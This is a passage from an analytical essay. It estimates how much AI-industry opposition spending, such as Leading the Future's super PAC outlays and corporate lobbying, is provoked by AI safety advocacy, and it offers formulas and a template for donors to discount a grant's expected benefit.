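A rough estimate can start with Leading the Future's $37.3 million of independent expenditures, rounded up to $40 million. If 30 to 80 per cent of that concerned safety rules, and advocacy caused 10 to 60 per cent of that part, then advocacy caused between $1.2 million ($40 million × 0.3 × 0.1) and $19.2 million ($40 million × 0.8 × 0.6) of the spending. The high estimate is sixteen times the low one.

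The counterfactual share contributes most to this range. Knowing its exact value would narrow the range to less than threefold, whereas knowing the exact safety share would still leave a sixfold range. Finding out why donors gave is therefore more useful than sorting advertisements by subject.

Mistakes in the gross figure can matter even more. The Campaign Legal Center total of over $180 million probably counts $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz twice. This double counting would add $24 million to the estimate at the highest shares.

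The motive for Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores is well documented, so separating that campaign from the rest of the group's spending narrows the range. The table lists the two separately and adds other opponents, using the shares estimated earlier. The lobbying figures cover January 2025 to June 2026.

| Opposition spending | Gross | Safety share | Counterfactual share | Backlash spending |
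|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future against Bores | $8 million | nearly 100% | 70–95% | $5.6–7.6 million |
| Leading the Future's other independent expenditures | $29.3 million | 24–82% | 10–40% | $0.7–9.6 million |
| Build American AI's preemption campaign | $10 million | 50–90% | 10–40% (assumed) | $0.5–3.6 million |
| OpenAI's federal lobbying | $5.2 million | 10–50% | 10–40% | $0.05–1 million |
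| Federal lobbying by Meta, Google and Microsoft | $74.1 million | 2–15% | 10–40% | $0.15–4.4 million |
| Total | $126.6 million | | | $7–26 million |

Leading the Future alone accounts for $6.3 million to $17.2 million. Build American AI's $10 million is the announced size of its campaign, and the group may have spent less. Across all rows, backlash makes up 6 to 21 per cent of gross spending.

The ends of the total range assume that every input is at its lowest or its highest at once. If the errors in the inputs were independent, the true figure would probably be nearer the middle. But the errors may well be correlated, because every counterfactual share in the table is too high if the industry would have organised without any safety advocacy.

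The biggest omission is Meta's state election committees, for which there is no reliable spending figure. If they spent all of the $65 million reportedly set aside for them, a safety share of 10 to 50 per cent and a counterfactual share of 10 to 40 per cent would add between $0.65 million and $13 million.

### What the next dollar provokes

Safety advocacy since 2023 provoked an estimated $7 million to $26 million of opposition spending in total. Dividing that by what advocates spent gives the average opposition spending provoked per dollar of advocacy. If advocates spent $100 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average is 7 to 26 cents.

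Even the average depends on which advocacy spending is included. Public First's money, for example, came too late to have provoked Leading the Future's launch. If only $40 million of the hypothetical $100 million came early enough to provoke opposition, the average rises to between 18 and 66 cents.

A donor to safety advocacy needs to know the response ratio, which is the extra opposition that one more dollar of advocacy provokes. This could be far from the average opposition per dollar. Setting up a super PAC is a large, one-time step. Now that Leading the Future exists, a grant to an established policy group may hardly affect the super PAC's budget, but a grant for a bill in a new state could bring in companies that had previously stayed out.

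The response ratio therefore has two parts, since existing opponents may spend more and new opponents may become more likely to join. Eric Neyman's guess for the Bores race, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, included both. He guessed that each donated dollar would add 24 cents of opposition spending through a super PAC spending more if it would have entered the race anyway, and another 10 cents through a greater chance that it would enter.

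### From the response ratio to a discount

Suppose a donor gives D dollars, and each dollar would achieve an amount of good e if opponents did not react. With a response ratio of r, opponents spend another r × D dollars. If each of those dollars undoes k times as much good as one of the donor's dollars achieves, the opponents undo r × D × k × e. The donor is left with D × e × (1 − r × k), so:

discount = response ratio × relative effect of an opposing dollar

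If dollars on both sides are equally effective, a 10 per cent discount means that each donated dollar provokes 10 cents of opposing spending. Neyman assumed that an opposing dollar was only a quarter as effective, so the same discount would correspond to 40 cents. If an opposing dollar were twice as effective as the donor's, the discount would correspond to 5 cents.

The cost of achieving a given result rises faster than the discount. A 10 per cent discount raises the cost by 11 per cent, and a 50 per cent discount doubles it. At a 100 per cent discount the grant achieves nothing, and beyond that it does harm.

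### How much an opposing dollar achieves

Neyman's figure of a quarter shouldn't be used for lobbying. It compares super PAC advertising with early campaign donations, which also help a candidate win endorsements. A grant to lobby for a bill has no such advantage, and research on lobbying suggests opponents of a bill usually get more for their money than its supporters.

In *Informational Lobbying*, Lerner (2020) reviewed research on lobbying Congress and was 70 per cent confident that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it. Hillier, in *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, cites a study in which 81 per cent of American advocates defending the status quo reported some success, compared with 41 per cent of those seeking change. Hillier expects this advantage to help the AI industry in Congress, where light regulation is the status quo.

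Those success rates don't show that a dollar of opposition is twice as effective, because most bills fail even when nobody pays to oppose them. The advantage can also change sides. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are now law, so in the fight over preemption, the industry is the side that needs Congress to act.

The most detailed measurement concerns the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have limited American carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, combined lobbying records with estimates of how much each listed company stood to gain or lose. The estimates came from comparing companies' share prices with prediction market odds on climate legislation, according to emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*.

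Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. Companies that expected to gain from the bill outspent those that expected to lose, but lobbying lowered its chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent. An analyst who subtracted the opponents' spending from the supporters' would have wrongly concluded that lobbying helped the bill.

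Meng and Rode put the expected cost to society of those 13 percentage points at $60 billion, or roughly $85 for every dollar that companies spent lobbying on either side. The estimate depends on a game-theoretic model of how the companies compete. Companies on both sides also had profits at stake, whereas many supporters of AI safety laws are charities. The result is still a good reason not to assume that each dollar spent on opposition does one dollar of harm.

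### Why spending can misstate the harm

Threats can influence politicians even if nobody carries them out. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) describes an interest group that gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she doesn't support its policy. If she refused, she would lose $2,000 and her opponent would gain $10,000, so she gives the group as much support as a $12,000 gift would otherwise have bought. Her opponent faces a similar threat and gives as much support as $8,000 would have bought. The group therefore gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000.

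The model could explain why industries that gain a lot from politics give so little. American sugar producers gained more than $1 billion from government protection in 1998, while their political action committees gave $2.8 million over two years. Chamon and Kaplan found that in House elections from 1984 to 1990, special interest groups gave mainly to candidates who won easily, and very rarely to both candidates in a race, as the model predicts. But a group that only wanted to befriend likely winners would give in much the same way, so the data don't show how large the threats were.

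Legal caps on contributions also limited how much those groups could threaten to give. Super PACs have no such cap, so the $20 million or so that Leading the Future had left after the midterms could influence legislators even while unspent. An estimate based only on spending would leave out that influence.

On the other hand, politicians may have taken the threat of industry spending into account before Leading the Future existed. The blogger danieleth argues that they always knew AI companies could spend heavily on elections, and that they were more surprised by the arrival of a well-funded rival. If so, the jump in industry spending in 2025 overstates the growth in the industry's influence.

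Diminishing returns also make large totals misleading. emLab reports that each extra dollar of lobbying on Waxman-Markey achieved less than the one before, whichever side spent it. danieleth notes that the first advertisements in a primary make a candidate known, while later ones are aimed at persuading voters who already know the candidate, which is harder. The last $300,000 of Leading the Future's campaign against Bores probably did less than the first $300,000, so the average effect per dollar of its $8 million probably overstates the harm from spending a little more.

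Spending against a candidate can help that candidate. Bores was already campaigning on Leading the Future's opposition in the autumn of 2025, before most of the attacks, and Neyman later thought the attacks had improved his chances. If so, the relative effect is negative, and the discount becomes a bonus. Industry support can also hurt a candidate if voters come to distrust anyone who accepts it.

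Supporters may also respond by giving more, as at least one donor to the Public First network did. This offsets some of the harm, but it takes money away from research or other advocacy if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. An estimate that includes the benefit of the extra support should also include this loss.

Some influence hardly depends on political spending. McKay (2013), in *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy*, surveyed lobbyists and found that wealthier groups did not necessarily win more often. Lobbyists did better if they had more experience in government and worked through more venues, such as committees and agencies. Money can help a group hire such lobbyists, but a technology executive who can phone the White House may not need them.

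### Whether opponents match every dollar

If opponents answered every dollar of advocacy with an equally effective dollar of their own, the discount would be 100 per cent and advocacy would achieve nothing. Some theory supports this worry. Lerner describes a model of "counteractive lobbying", in which groups lobby to offset pressure from the other side, so starting to lobby on a neglected issue can attract an opponent willing to spend more.

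But an opponent has reason to match a dollar only if it expects responding to be worth the cost. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) models contests in which a government spends political capital and interest groups spend money on lobbying. If the government moves first, it can deter a group from lobbying at all by spending more capital. If both sides move at the same time, the government loses this advantage, and groups do some lobbying even where the government has enough capital to be certain of winning.

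An early, visible commitment to a bill might discourage opponents in the same way, but late money might not. The comparison is loose because a government has powers that no advocacy group has. The model shows only that matching isn't inevitable.

In practice, opponents have not always matched the other side's spending. Leading the Future barely responded to the last-minute surge of spending for Bores, although it had plenty of cash. According to Lerner, most issues before Congress attract no lobbying, so some advocacy may never face an organised opponent. That is much less likely for a prominent AI safety bill than for a small technical provision.

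Even if opponents matched every new dollar, advocates could not safely cut their spending. Companies that start lobbying tend to continue, so withdrawing $1 million of advocacy might remove far less than $1 million of opposition. The response ratio for a new grant therefore shouldn't be used to predict the effect of ending one.

### Opposition that the estimate already includes

Donors can easily count the same opposition twice. The 42 per cent chance that Waxman-Markey would pass already included the effect of lobbying, so a donor who started with that figure should not have subtracted the effect again. A donor who started with 55 per cent would still have needed to subtract it.

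The same problem arises with discounts for repeal or dilution. Suppose a donor values a safety law at $50 million, and a $1 million grant raises its chance of passing from 40 to 45 per cent. The expected benefit is $2.5 million. The donor takes off 30 per cent for the risk that Congress will override the law, leaving $1.75 million, then subtracts $500,000 for the industry's preemption campaign. If that campaign is one reason for the 30 per cent discount, the donor has counted some of its harm twice.

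To avoid this, the donor can compare the risk of repeal with and without the grant. Say the risk is 25 per cent without the grant and 30 per cent with it. Without the grant, the law is worth 0.40 × 0.75 × $50 million, or $15 million. With the grant, it is worth 0.45 × 0.70 × $50 million, or $15.75 million. The grant therefore adds $750,000, which is less than its cost.

If the grant had not changed the risk of repeal, its benefit would have been $1.875 million, so the five extra percentage points of risk remove 60 per cent of it. The loss is this large because the added risk also applies in cases where the law would have passed without the grant. Backlash that threatens existing laws can therefore reduce a grant's benefit far more than backlash that only makes a new bill harder to pass.

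Estimates based on past results can also include opposition implicitly. A donor who values the final text of the RAISE Act, rather than the stricter version the legislature first passed, has already accounted for the concessions. If the grant's expected effect is estimated from earlier campaigns that faced normal industry lobbying, only opposition beyond that normal level belongs in the opposition term.

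### Three uses for the spending figures

Someone estimating opposition can use the spending figures as a single input value, an upper bound or a warning sign. Each use requires a different adjustment for late reports and the election cycle.

| Use | Figure needed | Reporting lag | Election-year correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point input | A discount for the particular grant | Use only periods with complete reports | Average over a full two-year cycle |
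| Upper bound | Opponents' total spending on safety rules | Allow for nonprofit spending not yet reported | Include the whole cycle, not just its busiest months |
| Alarm | Frequent figures for the same opponents | One or two days for most election advertising, 20 to 110 days for lobbying | Compare with other groups' spending over the same period |

The spending figures are least suited to supplying a single number, because no filing reports a ratio of industry response to safety advocacy. An estimator who needs a single number can choose one from a range, but should check whether using either end of the range would change the decision. Using only election-year data would exaggerate the normal level of opposition, so a two-year average is safer.

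The figures work better as an upper bound. If every safety share in the first table is at its highest, the opponents listed spent about $55 million against safety rules. Advocacy can't have caused more than that, even if the counterfactual share is 100 per cent. The bound applies only to spending, and a phone call or a threat to spend money can do harm without adding to the total. The bound also leaves out Meta's state committees and any other spending by Build American AI.

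The filings are best used to detect sudden changes, because an analyst can do that without knowing the exact safety share, provided that it stays about the same. Most election advertising becomes public within a day or two. In the final 20 days of a campaign, groups must disclose even a $1,000 purchase within a day, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. Lobbying reports arrive much later, and money spent on 1 January need not appear until 20 April.

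Full super PAC reports can also arrive too late to act on. Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026) notes that the full reports covering the end of the midterm campaign came out a month after the vote.

Without a correction for the election calendar, the measure would indicate a backlash every other autumn. Greenwood (2026) reports in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* that the pro-Trump super PAC spent more than $170 million of its roughly $471 million in the last three weeks. An AI super PAC that did the same would not necessarily be reacting to anything safety advocates had done.

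AI super PACs have existed for only one election cycle, so their spending can't be compared with an earlier cycle, but it can be measured as a share of all outside spending. PaidForPolitics counts $777.4 million of outside money in the 2026 primaries and $3.2 billion in the general election. Leading the Future spent roughly $27 million in the primaries, or 3.5 per cent of the total, and $10 million in the general election, or 0.3 per cent. The fall in its share, about 90 per cent, is a much clearer change than the fall of a little over 60 per cent in its spending. A preference for safe seats could explain the fall in share as well as a retreat could.

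Comparing each quarter's lobbying spending with the same quarter a year earlier removes most seasonal effects. An analyst should look for the cause of a sudden rise, because it could be a dispute over military contracts or export controls rather than a safety bill.

### A template for an estimate

The template below is filled in for a hypothetical $1 million grant supporting a safety bill in a state that has not yet passed one. The response ratio and relative effect are judgements, so the estimator should write down the reasons for them.

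| Line | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefit before opponents react to the grant | $2.5 million |
| 2 | Opposition already included in line 1 | Existing lobbying and the normal risk of repeal |
| 3 | Backlash spending so far, and the date of the latest reports | $7–26 million, election spending to November 2026 |
| 4 | Response ratio for this grant | 0.05–0.40 |
| 5 | Relative effect of an opposing dollar | 0.5–2 |
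| 6 | Discount (line 4 × line 5) | 2.5–80% |
| 7 | Extra risk to laws that would exist without the grant | $0–0.3 million |
| 8 | Benefit after opposition (line 1 less the discount and line 7) | $0.2–2.4 million |

Line 3 is a check on line 4 and isn't used in the calculation. A response ratio far above any plausible average would need a good explanation. The low end of line 4 assumes that an organised industry will hardly react to one more grant, and the high end is slightly above Neyman's 34 cents.

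The range in line 8 is too wide to show whether the grant is worth making, but the donor can work backwards from the grant's cost. Leaving aside line 7, the benefit stays above $1 million as long as the discount is below 60 per cent. If dollars on both sides are equally effective, opponents would have to spend 60 cents for each dollar of the grant to produce a discount that large. If an opposing dollar is twice as effective, they would need to spend only 30 cents, and Neyman's guess for the Bores race was higher than 30 cents.
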